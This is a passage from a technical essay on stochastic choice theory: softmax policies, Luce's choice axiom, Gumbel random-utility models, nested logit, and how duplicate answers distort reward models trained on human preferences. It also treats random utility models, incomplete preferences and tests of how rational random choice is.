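The weak form is the same as transitivity on the majority reading. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that we should expect the strong form if choice probabilities reflect only the options' positions on a one-dimensional scale. Softmax policies satisfy the strong form. If x is worth at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then the difference in value between x and z is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either. In the robot's case, two differences that each give a choice probability of 0.818 add up to one that gives a probability of 0.953.

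A POST agent that chooses between options of different lengths with even odds fails even the weak form. It chooses l1 over s1 half the time and s1 over l2 half the time, so it should choose l1 over l2 at least half the time, but it never does. It satisfies a slightly looser condition that Ok and Tserenjigmid call "almost weak", which applies only if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both strictly above one half. The agent has a strict majority only for s2 over s1 and for l2 over l1, and these pairs share no option, so the condition never applies.

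Now suppose the agent chooses any long trajectory over any short one 60% of the time. It passes the weak form, and on the majority reading it has a complete and transitive ranking, with l2 first, then l1, s2 and s1. It also passes the moderate form. For instance, it always chooses l2 over l1, and it chooses l1 over s2 60% of the time, so the moderate form requires it to choose l2 over s2 at least 60% of the time, which it does. It fails the strong form, which requires it to choose l2 over s2 every time.

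The majority reading is therefore very sensitive to small biases. If the agent takes a long trajectory 50.1% of the time, that trajectory counts as preferred, even if the agent earns one dollar in it and could have earned two in the short one. With a cutoff of 0.9, the same bias makes no difference. An observer also can never confirm that the odds are exactly even. A share of 51% lies two standard errors above one half only after about 10,000 choices, and smaller biases take more choices to detect.

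People often violate the strong form, and Ok and Tserenjigmid use an example from Amos Tversky to argue that this can be sensible. A New Yorker tosses a coin to choose between trips to Paris and Rome. She still does so when the Paris trip becomes a dollar cheaper, although she always takes the cheaper Paris trip over the full-price one. No cutoff gives her a ranking that is both complete and transitive. If rationality required such a ranking, her choices would count as less rational than any others, a conclusion they call absurd.

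A softmax policy with one temperature doesn't fit her behaviour. If a dollar is worth 0.01 to an agent with a temperature of 1, it chooses a Paris trip with a one-dollar discount over the same trip at full price only 50.25% of the time. The agent is almost as undecided between the two prices as it is between Paris and Rome. With one temperature, it cannot be undecided between two very different options and also reliably choose a slightly improved version of one of them over the original.

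### Luce's axiom and tie-breaking

Under a softmax policy, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is in the menu. This is Luce's choice axiom, a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce considered it a standard of rationality for random choice, and a theorem that Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* supports his view. They show that an agent satisfies the axiom if and only if we can describe its choices in two steps. In the first step, the agent uses a complete and transitive ranking to find the best options in the menu. In the second, it chooses among these at random, in proportion to fixed positive weights:

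p(a, A) = exp(α(a)) / Σ exp(α(b)) if a is among the best options in A, and 0 otherwise.

Here p(a, A) is the probability of choosing a from the menu A, the sum runs over the best options in A, and α(a) measures how strongly the agent favors a when breaking ties.

The theorem gives a complete ranking, but that ranking is uninformative for a softmax policy. Under the theorem's definition, the agent weakly prefers a to b if it sometimes chooses a over b, which is the certainty reading with all other pairs counted as ties. A softmax policy gives every option a positive probability, so all the options are tied for best. The robot's values of 0, 1.5 and 3 then serve only as tie-breaking weights, and its tendency to take the fast route over the slow one 95% of the time counts as a bias between equally good routes.

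Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that such weights could capture past experiences or mental associations that affect a choice without making any option better. This is a strange description of the robot, whose designers built the values into its objective. We can test it by changing the temperature. The same authors show that their two-step rule is the limit of a softmax with weights

exp(u(a)/λ + α(a))

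as the noise level λ approaches zero, where u(a) is the utility of a. Lowering the noise magnifies differences in utility and leaves the biases as they are.

Suppose the medium and fast routes both have a utility of 1 and the slow route has a utility of 0, but the robot has a bias of 5 towards the slow route, 0 towards the medium route and log 2 towards the fast route. At a noise level of 1, it takes the slow route 95% of the time. At 0.1, it takes the slow route 0.2% of the time. As the noise approaches zero, it takes the medium route one third of the time and the fast route two thirds of the time.

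In the original example, the robot takes the fast route about 20 times as often as the slow one at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio rises to about 10 trillion, as we would expect if the values measure how good the routes are to the robot. If this were only a bias, the ratio would stay at 20. An observer who sees the robot at only one temperature cannot tell these cases apart, because the choices depend only on the sum of u/λ and α.

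A similar bias appears when developers penalize a language model for departing from a reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies each option's reference probability by the exponential of its value divided by the temperature, so the logarithm of the reference probability replaces α.

The two-step rule allows an agent to choose some options with certainty and others at random, as a POST agent does, but it still excludes the two-lengths example. On a menu of s1, l1 and l2, Luce's axiom requires the agent to choose s1 as often as l1 and as often as l2, because it does so when offered s1 with either one alone. The axiom also requires the agent never to choose l1 when l2 is available. All three probabilities would then have to be zero, but they must add up to one. The same contradiction arises if the agent takes long trajectories 60% of the time.

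The table compares the readings. On every reading except the majority one, when an agent prefers neither of two options, we can count the pair as a tie or as a gap. On the majority reading, the agent prefers neither option only when the odds are exactly even, and the definition counts that case as a tie.

| Reading | The robot's softmax policy | Two-lengths example with even odds between lengths | Two-lengths example with 60% for long |
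|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, with ties | Complete and transitive, with all routes tied | Complete but not transitive | Complete but not transitive |
| Certainty, with gaps | Transitive, with gaps between all routes | Transitive, with gaps in all four short–long pairs | Transitive, with gaps in all four short–long pairs |
| Majority | Complete and transitive, in order of value | Complete but not transitive | Complete and transitive, with both long trajectories above both short ones |
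| Threshold of 0.9, with ties | Complete but not transitive | Complete but not transitive | Complete but not transitive |
| Threshold of 0.9, with gaps | Transitive, with a preference only for fast over slow | Transitive, with gaps in all four short–long pairs | Transitive, with gaps in all four short–long pairs |

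## When can softmax choices be written as fixed utility plus noise?

We can describe a softmax agent as having a fixed utility for each option, adding random noise to these utilities each time it chooses, and taking the option with the highest total. In this section, an agent prefers x to y if x has the higher fixed utility. With the noise that produces a softmax, the agent also chooses x over y more than half the time, so this definition agrees with the majority reading. Whether the description fits depends on how the agent chooses from menus of three or more options.

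### From Luce's axiom to the exponential

Luce stated his choice axiom in 1959 for a menu S inside a larger menu A. The probability of choosing x from A must equal the probability of choosing something in S from A, times the probability of choosing x from S alone:

p(x, A) = p(S, A) · p(x, S).

For example, the delivery robot could first decide whether to take one of its two faster routes, then choose between them as if the slow route did not exist.

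Now let S contain only x and y. If we write the axiom once for x and once for y and divide, p(S, A) cancels:

p(x, A) / p(y, A) = p(x, S) / p(y, S).

The right side does not depend on the rest of A, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If no probability is zero, we can pick any option as a reference and give every option x a weight w(x), equal to how many times as often the agent chooses x as the reference. Since the probabilities in a menu add up to one,

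p(x, A) = w(x) / Σ w(b),

where the sum runs over all options b in A. With the slow route as the reference, the robot's weights are 1, 4.48 and 20.09, so it takes the three routes 3.9%, 17.5% and 78.6% of the time.

Any such rule is a softmax if we define the value of x as τ log w(x). *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) therefore treats Luce's rule and the multinomial logit, as economists call the softmax, as the same model. But here we have inferred the values from the choices. A designer starts with values and wants to know which choice rule to apply to them, and IIA is not enough to determine that rule.

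Pitis adds the assumption that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. Write ψ(d) for the ratio at a difference of d. If a is worth d₁ more than b, and b is worth d₂ more than c, then multiplying the ratio of a to b by the ratio of b to c gives the ratio of a to c, so

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(d/τ) for some positive τ, and the policy is a softmax. Luce made the same argument.

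With only two options, there is no third ratio to match, so the choice probability can be any increasing function of the difference in value, as long as the two probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot sees only two routes at a time and adds normally distributed noise to their values. If we set the noise so that the robot takes the medium route over the slow one 81.8% of the time, as before, it takes the fast route over the slow one 96.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% under softmax. The odds for fast over slow are then 27.6 to 1, whereas multiplying the odds for fast over medium by those for medium over slow (4.48 × 4.48) gives only 20.1. IIA allows this because it requires a pair's odds to stay the same across menus, and here each pair appears in only one menu.

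Developers often train language models on comparisons between two answers. Pitis points out that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does not imply the exponential form when choices are only between pairs. To derive that form from pairs alone, we have to assume directly that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call this Luce's Product Rule.

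### Adding Gumbel noise

An agent's choices follow a softmax if it draws a separate noise term ε(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each option, computes q(a) + τ ε(a), and takes the option with the highest total. In the Gumbel distribution, the probability that a draw is at most t is exp(−exp(−t)). Draws average about 0.577, and large positive draws are more common than equally large negative ones.

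To find how often it takes a, divide every total by τ, which does not change their order, and write v(a) = q(a)/τ. The density of a's total at t is exp(v(a) − t) exp(−exp(v(a) − t)). The probability that b's total is below t is exp(−exp(v(b) − t)). Multiplying the first expression by the second for every other option b gives

exp(v(a) − t) exp(−W exp(−t)), with W = Σ exp(v(b)),

where the sum now includes a. Adding this up over all t, with the substitution z = exp(−t), gives

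∫ exp(v(a)) exp(−Wz) dz = exp(v(a)) / W,

where z runs from zero to infinity. This is exactly the softmax probability of a.

At a temperature of 1, the robot's noise draws might be 2.1 for the slow route, 0.4 for the medium one and −1.2 for the fast one. Adding these to the fixed utilities gives totals of 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, so the robot takes the slow route, as it does in 3.9% of cases.

In 1974, Daniel McFadden used this model as the basis for a method of studying people's choices. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) credits him with formalizing random utility models and introducing the multinomial logit as a practical way to estimate preferences from choice data.

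John Yellott proved a converse in 1977. Suppose an agent chooses among at least three options by adding noise to each option's fixed utility and taking the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, the choices satisfy IIA if and only if the noise is Gumbel, up to its scale and mean. All of these conditions are necessary. With two options, only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and other noise distributions can give that difference the same distribution that Gumbel noise does. Without independence, we could add the same random amount to every option's total, which would change the distribution of the noise but none of the choices.

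Other kinds of noise can easily break IIA. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent draws a possible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. In an example from Pitis, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and c is always worth 3. When only a and b are available, a has the higher value in three of the four equally likely cases, so the agent takes a three times as often as b. When c is added, a is highest in two cases, b in one and c in one, so the agent takes a only twice as often as b.

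### Does the agent really draw a utility?

Yellott's theorem assumes that an agent's utilities contain independent noise of this kind and describes what that noise must be like, so it does not show that the noise exists.

Some programs carry out the procedure literally. In Gumbel-max sampling, the program divides each option's value by the temperature, adds a Gumbel draw to each result, and returns the option with the highest total. Other programs calculate the softmax probabilities first and divide the interval from zero to one among the options. The slow route might get the numbers up to 0.039, the medium route those from 0.039 to 0.214, and the fast route the rest. The program then draws a single random number and returns the route whose part contains it, without calculating a disturbed utility for any route.

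The two programs have the same choice probabilities for every menu, so choice frequencies cannot distinguish them, but rerunning them with the same random numbers can. Suppose the second program draws 0.2, which selects the medium route. If we remove the slow route and rerun the program with the same draw, the medium route gets the numbers up to 0.182, so 0.2 now selects the fast route. Removing a route that the robot did not take has changed its choice. This cannot happen with Gumbel-max sampling if each route keeps its draw, because the highest total stays the highest when we remove a lower one.

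The same ambiguity arises in models of groups of people. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a population where each person chooses by a softmax has the same overall choice probabilities as one where each person reliably picks their favourite, but favourites vary from person to person. So we can't tell from a good softmax fit alone whether each chooser's ranking fluctuates, different choosers have different rankings, or the chooser picks options at random with set probabilities.

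### Noise over many steps

In 1987, John Rust applied the idea to a sequence of choices by studying when Harold Zurcher, who maintained a fleet of buses, replaced their engines. In a dynamic logit model of this kind, a Gumbel shock changes the reward of each action in each period. The decision-maker sees the current shocks before acting, but not future ones, and always takes the best action. The choices look random only to the economist, who does not see the shocks.

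To plan ahead, he needs the expected value of the best action in each state he might reach. The probability that every total is below t is the product of the probabilities above, exp(−W exp(−t)). This is a Gumbel distribution shifted by log W, so the highest total averages log W + 0.577. Multiplying by τ gives

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ) + 0.577τ.

Apart from the last term, this is the soft Bellman equation. In *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, Mai and Jaillet (2020) state that, for tasks without a last step, a process with an entropy bonus and one with independent Gumbel shocks have the same values and optimal policy after a constant shift in rewards. They credit Stefano Ermon and colleagues with showing this in 2015 for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

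The shift matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, because without it the shocks add an average of 0.577τ at every step. If we subtract that average, the agent with shocks behaves exactly like the agent with the bonus.

In the two-door example, the room on the right is worth 2.408 to both agents at a temperature of 1. The agent with the bonus gets 0.832 of this from entropy, which rewards it for spreading its choices. For the agent with shocks, the same 0.832 is the average shock to the action it takes, because it tends to take an action when that action's shock is high, and having more actions gives it more chances of a high shock.

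In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and schedule activities. They find the same soft Bellman recursion in dynamic logit models and inverse reinforcement learning, but warn that sharing a recursion does not make the models' terms interchangeable as accounts of behaviour. For instance, a reward that reproduces people's current routes may not predict how they would respond to a road closure.

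Mai and Jaillet show that adding noise to fixed utilities also cannot describe every agent with a bonus for spreading its choices. With at least three actions, some bonuses other than entropy lead to policies that no single fixed distribution of shocks can reproduce for all rewards. To cover these bonuses, they use the most favourable distribution in a set instead of a single fixed one.

Pitis leaves open whether IIA at each step implies IIA between whole trajectories. The two doors give a partial answer, because they show that softmax choices at every step do not guarantee IIA between trajectories. Without discounting, the agent chooses among its four trajectories, worth 2.2, 2, 1 and 0, as if they were options in one softmax menu. It takes the left door 1.22 times as often as it takes the right door followed by the action worth 2, and removing the action worth 0 does not change this ratio.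 With a discount factor of 0.9, the ratio is 1.247, and removing the action worth 0 lowers it to 1.235.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which is better known in a later version about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which he doesn't care about. We would expect him to keep driving half the time and to take each bus a quarter of the time. But under IIA he must still drive as often as he takes the red bus, and since he takes the two buses equally often, he must drive only a third of the time.

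The softmax makes this mistake because it treats the noise for the two buses as independent. If rain makes the red bus more attractive than driving today, it does the same for the blue bus, so their noise should be almost identical. With independent noise, the second bus gives the commuter an extra chance to find a bus attractive.

Pitis applies the objection to a language model choosing among eleven answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax chooses one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time and the distinct answer about 9%. Changing the temperature makes no difference, because all the values are equal. For the model to choose the distinct answer half the time, that answer's value would have to exceed the others' by about 2.3 times the temperature. The probabilities therefore depend on whether we count paraphrases as separate options, even if no answer's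 value changes.

McFadden's nested logit model (1978) deals with duplicates by grouping similar options into nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an option within it, both by softmax, but each nest k has its own temperature τₖ. The value of a nest is the log-sum-exp of its options at that temperature:

Iₖ = τₖ log Σ exp(q(b)/τₖ),

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The agent chooses between nests by a softmax over these values at a temperature τ. If τₖ equals τ for every nest, the result is an ordinary softmax. A lower τₖ corresponds to noise that the options in a nest largely share.

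With the ten paraphrases in one nest, the agent chooses a paraphrase 76% of the time if τₖ is half of τ, and 56% if τₖ is a tenth of τ. This share approaches one half as τₖ approaches zero. IIA still holds within a nest, but someone has to decide which options belong in the same nest. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) replaces the softmax with nested logit and related models for agents that learn by trial and error which action gives the highest reward.

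### Evidence from language models

Nested logit also predicts that, for a given difference in value, people choose the better option more often when the two options are similar, because the temperature within a nest is lower. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using about 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is a softmax for pairs.

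After dropping ties, they found that the log-odds for votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their votes without ties, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

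Counting ties shrank the effect for versions to about 1.2, and a smaller set of newer votes showed the same pattern less clearly. The votes also come from many people. If voters differ in how much they care about a trait that related models share, the totals can show this effect even if every voter's own choices satisfy Luce's axiom.

Choices between two answers can only test whether odds multiply along chains, so Bakshi and colleagues also asked language models to choose among three. When they pooled the choices over prompts, a near-copy of one answer drew choices mostly from that answer, as in the bus example, but it shifted the odds by only about 10%. Within single prompts, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four models.

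IIA can also fail for reasons unrelated to similarity. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), IIA was the least satisfied of six axioms across all the models tested, but the largest violations came from models with a strong bias towards options in certain positions. *Prism-1* (2026) describes a way of scoring options that satisfies Luce's axiom by design, so that neither an option's position nor the other options affect its score.

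### What duplicates do to reward models

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to guide the training of a language model. Xu and colleagues showed in 2023 how IIA can make a reward model learn the wrong ranking. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

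When each training example contained one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each example contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers were similar and split 70% of the choices, so each won about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer won 30%. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore rates the GPT-3.5 answer higher. The experiment was small, but the same arithmetic applies whenever near-duplicates split choices among themselves.

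With pairs, Xu and colleagues found no such failure in standard reward training, but one alternative method did fail. It trains the language model so that its own probabilities match people's choices. If 60% of people favour an idea that can be expressed in 10 ways and 40% favour one that can be expressed in 100 ways, the trained model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang later proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that when annotators disagree, adding a near-duplicate answer can also substantially change the rewards that standard training learns from pairwise comparisons. The usual method ranks answers by their average win rate against all others. Suppose a beats b 65% of the time and c 60% of the time, while b beats c 80% of the time. Then a averages 62.5% and b averages 57.5%, so a ranks higher. If we add a copy of c, a's average falls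 to 61.7% and b's rises to 65%, so b moves ahead even though annotators' preferences between a and b haven't changed.

Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. They prove that it keeps the rewards stable, and in a case study with one prompt and language models as annotators, duplicates affected it much less than they affected the standard method. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proposes robustness to near-duplicates as a first benchmark for reward learning. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) extends training to choices from larger sets of answers, but one of its methods still assumes independent Gumbel noise.

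### Duplicates and the two-lengths example

The two-lengths example violates Luce's axiom, so independent Gumbel noise around fixed utilities cannot produce it. If we add l2 to a menu of s1 and l1, the probability of l1 falls from one half to zero, while s1 can stay at one half. In that case, l2 takes its share from l1, the option most like it, much as in the bus example.

A nested logit with one nest for each length comes close. Suppose s1 and l1 have a fixed utility of 0 and l2 has 3, with a temperature of 0.5 within each length and 10 between lengths. On pairs, this agent chooses exactly like the two-temperature agent that imitated a POST agent at a cutoff of 0.9. Adding l2 to the menu reduces the probability of l1 from 50% to 0.14%, but that of s1 only from 50% to 43%. The agent's fixed utilities rank all the trajectories, but the noise shared by trajectories of the same length hides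 most of this ranking.

Luce's original axiom also allows the exact example, because he treated zero probabilities separately. He required constant ratios only in menus where no option is always chosen over another. If the agent never chooses y over x, his axiom lets us delete y from any menu that contains x without changing the other probabilities. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* connects later work on zero probabilities to a theorem in Luce's book.

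The two-lengths agent satisfies this version of the axiom. We can delete l1 from the menu of s1, l1 and l2, which leaves s1 and l2 with even odds. We can describe all the agent's choices with a two-step rule. It first discards every trajectory that is always worse than another in the menu, then chooses at random among the rest. The first step needs only the preferences for s2 over s1 and for l2 over l1. Unlike the two-step rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which begins with a complete ranking, this rule never compares a short trajectory with a long one.

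## Does a random utility model imply one preference behind the choices?

The two-lengths agent could also make its choices by following a complete ranking every time. Suppose it tosses a fair coin before each choice. On heads, it ranks the trajectories s2, s1, l2, l1 from best to worst, so every short one is above every long one. On tails, it ranks them l2, l1, s2, s1. It then takes the highest-ranked trajectory on the menu.

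Both rankings put s2 above s1 and l2 above l1, so the agent always takes the trajectory with the higher payoff when two have the same length. Between a short trajectory and a long one, it takes the short one on heads and the long one on tails. When all four are available, it takes s2 half the time and l2 half the time. It therefore chooses like a POST agent, although it has a complete and transitive ranking each time it chooses.

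### Drawing a ranking at random

The coin-tossing agent fits a random utility model in the general sense. Such a model assigns a probability to every complete and transitive ranking without ties. For each choice, the agent draws a ranking and takes the best available option under it. Fixed utility plus noise is a special case, because each draw of the noise ranks the options by their totals. The general model doesn't require an original ranking from which the others depart.

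If μ(R) is the probability of ranking R, the probability of choosing x from menu A is

ρ(x, A) = Σ μ(R),

where the sum runs over all rankings in which x is the best option in A. The probabilities μ(R) must be the same for every menu, since otherwise the model could fit any choices at all.

In 1960, H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak asked which choice probabilities a random utility model can produce. The simplest requirement is regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already on it. This holds because any ranking that puts one of the original options first in the larger menu also puts it first in the smaller one. A shopper who buys a mid-priced camera more often once the shop also stocks a very expensive one violates regularity, so no random utility model fits her choices.

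Regularity guarantees that some random utility model fits the choices when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose the holidaymaker chooses the coast over the mountains 50% of the time, and adding either a lake or a city to the menu lowers the coast's share to 40%. If she chooses by drawing a ranking at random, the lake displaces the coast in 10% of draws, and so does the city. Together they can displace it in at most 20%, so she must still choose the coast at least 30% of the time when all four options are available. If she chooses it only 10% of the time, her choices satisfy regularity for the coast, but no random utility model fits them.

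Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a full list of conditions of this kind is sufficient. For every option x and every menu A containing x, the conditions require

Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) ρ(x, B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all menus B that contain A, and |A| is the number of options in A. In a random utility model, this sum is the probability that x ranks above everything else in A and below everything outside A, so it cannot be negative. For the coast and the menu of coast and mountains, the holidaymaker's sum is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1, or −0.2. If choices from a finite set of options satisfy all the conditions, some distribution over rankings produces them.

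### Two claims about completeness

A random utility model assumes that every ranking the agent draws is complete and transitive, but it doesn't imply that the agent itself has a single such ranking.

Economists often apply the model to populations, where the two claims are easy to distinguish. Each person has a ranking, and the probabilities describe what share of people have each one, so there is no need to assume that the population has a ranking of its own. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a version for individuals in 1995. In their version, as Braga describes it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each person has a set of rankings and draws one for each decision.

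In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, Youmbi (2024) found that spending data from British households contradicted random utility models but fitted a model in which each consumer's preferences may be intransitive.

Even when the first claim holds, the majority reading can give the agent circular preferences. Suppose the holidaymaker has three equally likely moods. From best to worst, her ranking is coast, mountains, city in the first mood; mountains, city, coast in the second; and city, coast, mountains in the third. She then chooses the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast, each two times out of three. Her majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though her ranking in each mood is transitive.

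Random utility models limit how strong such a cycle can be. Any one ranking matches at most two of the cycle's three steps, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. For the earlier agent with circular preferences, they add up to about 2.13 (four fifths plus twice two thirds), so no random utility model fits its choices.

### The unanimity relation

In a random utility model, the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. On the certainty reading, the agent prefers x to y exactly when this probability is one, which means that every ranking with positive probability puts x above y. We call this preference relation the unanimity relation of those rankings.

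The unanimity relation is transitive, because if every ranking puts x above y and y above z, every ranking also puts x above z. But it ranks every pair only if the agent always draws the same ranking, since any two different rankings order at least one pair differently. In the two-lengths example, the only pairs that both rankings order the same way are s2 above s1 and l2 above l1. The agent therefore has no strict preference in any of the four short–long pairs. If its weak preferences are transitive, all four are preference gaps, by the sweetening argument.

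Rankings can disagree without there being a preference gap. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c. It always chooses a or b over c or d, and it chooses between a and b, or between c and d, with even odds. We could treat a and b as tied, and c and d as tied, which gives a complete and transitive preference. But the two-lengths agent's missing preferences cannot all be ties.

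The agent that chooses among a, b, c and d also shows that choices may not reveal which rankings an agent draws. If it instead tossed a coin between the rankings a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, neither of which is one of the original two, it would choose with the same probabilities from every menu. Pairwise choices determine the unanimity relation, so that relation is the same in both cases.

For the two-lengths agent, the choices do identify the rankings. The agent chooses s1 over l2 half the time. Every ranking it uses must put s2 above s1 and l2 above l1, so any ranking with s1 above l2 must be s2, s1, l2, l1. That ranking therefore has probability one half. By the same reasoning, the agent's choices between l1 and s2 show that the ranking l2, l1, s2, s1 also has probability one half.

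On the certainty reading, random utility models can produce any transitive pattern of strict preferences over finitely many options. If the agent has no preference between x and y, we can extend its preferences to one complete ranking with x above y and another with y above x. If the model gives every such extension a positive probability, the rankings all agree only on the original preferences. By contrast, a softmax read with a threshold can produce only semiorders.

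Independent Gumbel noise makes the unanimity relation empty. A large enough draw can move any option above any other, so every ranking has positive probability and the agent is never certain to choose one option over another. Epsilon-greedy exploration has the same effect. We can describe it as using the agent's best estimate of the ranking with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random ranking otherwise, so every ranking again has positive probability.

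A cutoff below one would let us ignore the unlikely rankings, but it would no longer guarantee transitivity. Suppose an agent draws the ranking x, y, z 60% of the time, y, z, x 20% of the time, and z, x, y 20% of the time. It chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, but x over z only 60% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.7, it prefers x to y and y to z but not x to z, which never happens with a softmax policy.

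### Sets of utility functions

Decision theorists also use unanimity to describe incomplete preferences without any random choice. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the best-known result of this kind. It concerns preferences between lotteries that are transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same if we mix both with a third lottery in the same proportions. They showed that such preferences have a multi-utility representation, a set of utility functions such that

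p is weakly preferred to q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in the set.

If the set contains a single utility function, the model is ordinary expected utility, and the preferences are complete. If one function gives lottery p a higher expected utility than lottery q, and another function does the reverse, the agent has a preference gap between p and q.

A random utility model assigns probabilities to the utility functions in a multi-utility representation and assumes the agent acts on whichever one is drawn. The multi-utility representation alone doesn't predict what the agent does when the functions disagree. The agent could toss a coin, keep what it already has or ask somebody else. The representation does distinguish indifference from a preference gap. The agent is indifferent between two options if every function gives them the same value, and has a gap if some functions rank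 the first option higher and others the second. A random utility model cannot make this distinction from choices alone.

Extending unanimity from outcomes to lotteries has a surprising consequence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping her current fruit and a trade in which she gains four apples and loses two oranges, or between keeping it and a trade in which she gains four oranges and loses two apples. A lottery with an even chance of each trade gives her one extra apple and one extra orange on average.

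We can describe her choices with a random utility model. Suppose she has two moods, each half the time. In the first, she values an apple at 0.9 and an orange at 0.1, and in the second, she values them the other way round. The trade that gains apples is worth 3.4 to her in the first mood and −1.4 in the second, and the reverse trade is worth −1.4 in the first and 3.4 in the second. She therefore accepts each trade half the time, but she always accepts the lottery, because its expected value is 1 in both moods. On the certainty reading, she prefers the lottery to her current fruit without preferring either of its outcomes to that fruit.

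Lederman finds this implausible because the consumer will get only one of the two outcomes, and she prefers neither to what she has. He proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, this axiom conflicts with independence and several other plausible requirements when preferences are incomplete, but not when they are complete. A defender of multi-utility representations can answer that the lottery is worth accepting at either rate of exchange, so the consumer doesn't need to settle on one.

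### How rational is a mixture of rankings?

We can ask whether the choices of a random utility model fit a single transitive preference without requiring that preference to be complete. Ok and Tserenjigmid test this by approximating random choice with deterministic choice. They use Fishburn's rule, which counts an option as acceptable if it is at least λ times as likely to be chosen as the most likely option in the menu. The agent passes at λ if there is one transitive preference, possibly incomplete, such that the acceptable options in every menu are exactly those to which the agent prefers no other option in the menu.

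They apply the test at every λ. One agent is at least as rational as another if it passes at every λ where the other passes. An agent is maximally rational if it passes at every λ above zero and up to one, and minimally rational if it never passes.

Luce's model is maximally rational. On the threshold reading of a softmax, an option x with weight w(x) is acceptable exactly when no option y in the menu satisfies λw(y) > w(x). So for each λ, the acceptable options in every menu are explained by one preference, in which the agent prefers y to x if λw(y) > w(x).

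The choices in a random utility model do not always fit one preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a politician who acts as a committed Republican or a committed socialist with equal probability every time he expresses an opinion. As a Republican he ranks low taxes first, moderate taxes second and high taxes last, and as a socialist he ranks them in reverse. When moderate taxes are paired with either alternative, he chooses them half the time, so they are acceptable in both pairs at every λ. If no option is preferred to moderate taxes, they should also be acceptable when all three options are available. But he never chooses them from all three, so his choices fail this test at every λ, which makes him minimally rational.

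If he were a Republican 90% of the time, he would fail the test only for λ up to one ninth. At higher values, his socialist choices are too rare to affect the result. More generally, an agent that mixes two rankings with fixed probabilities is maximally rational unless the rankings put some three options in exactly opposite orders.

The two-lengths agent therefore passes the test at every λ. Any three of its trajectories include two of the same length, and both rankings put these two in the same order. By this standard, the agent is as rational as a softmax policy. If the test did not allow incomplete preferences, the agent would fail at every λ, like the New Yorker choosing between Paris and Rome.

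The verdict on the politician is easier to dispute than the mathematics. Suppose a family cannot decide whether a large garden or a short commute matters more. One house has the largest garden and the longest commute, another has the smallest garden and the shortest commute, and a third comes second on both. If the family tosses a coin to decide which feature counts, it never buys the third house when all three are available, but it would choose that house half the time against either of the others alone. The family chooses like the politician, and this seems reasonable for a single purchase. It fails the test because the test requires any option that is acceptable against each of the others alone to be acceptable in the full menu too.

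Epsilon-greedy agents fail for a different reason. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes a worse action about 0.053 times as often as the best one when only those two are available, but about 0.036 times as often when all three are. When λ is between these ratios, the second-best action is acceptable in every pair but not in the full menu. Outside this narrow range, the agent passes.

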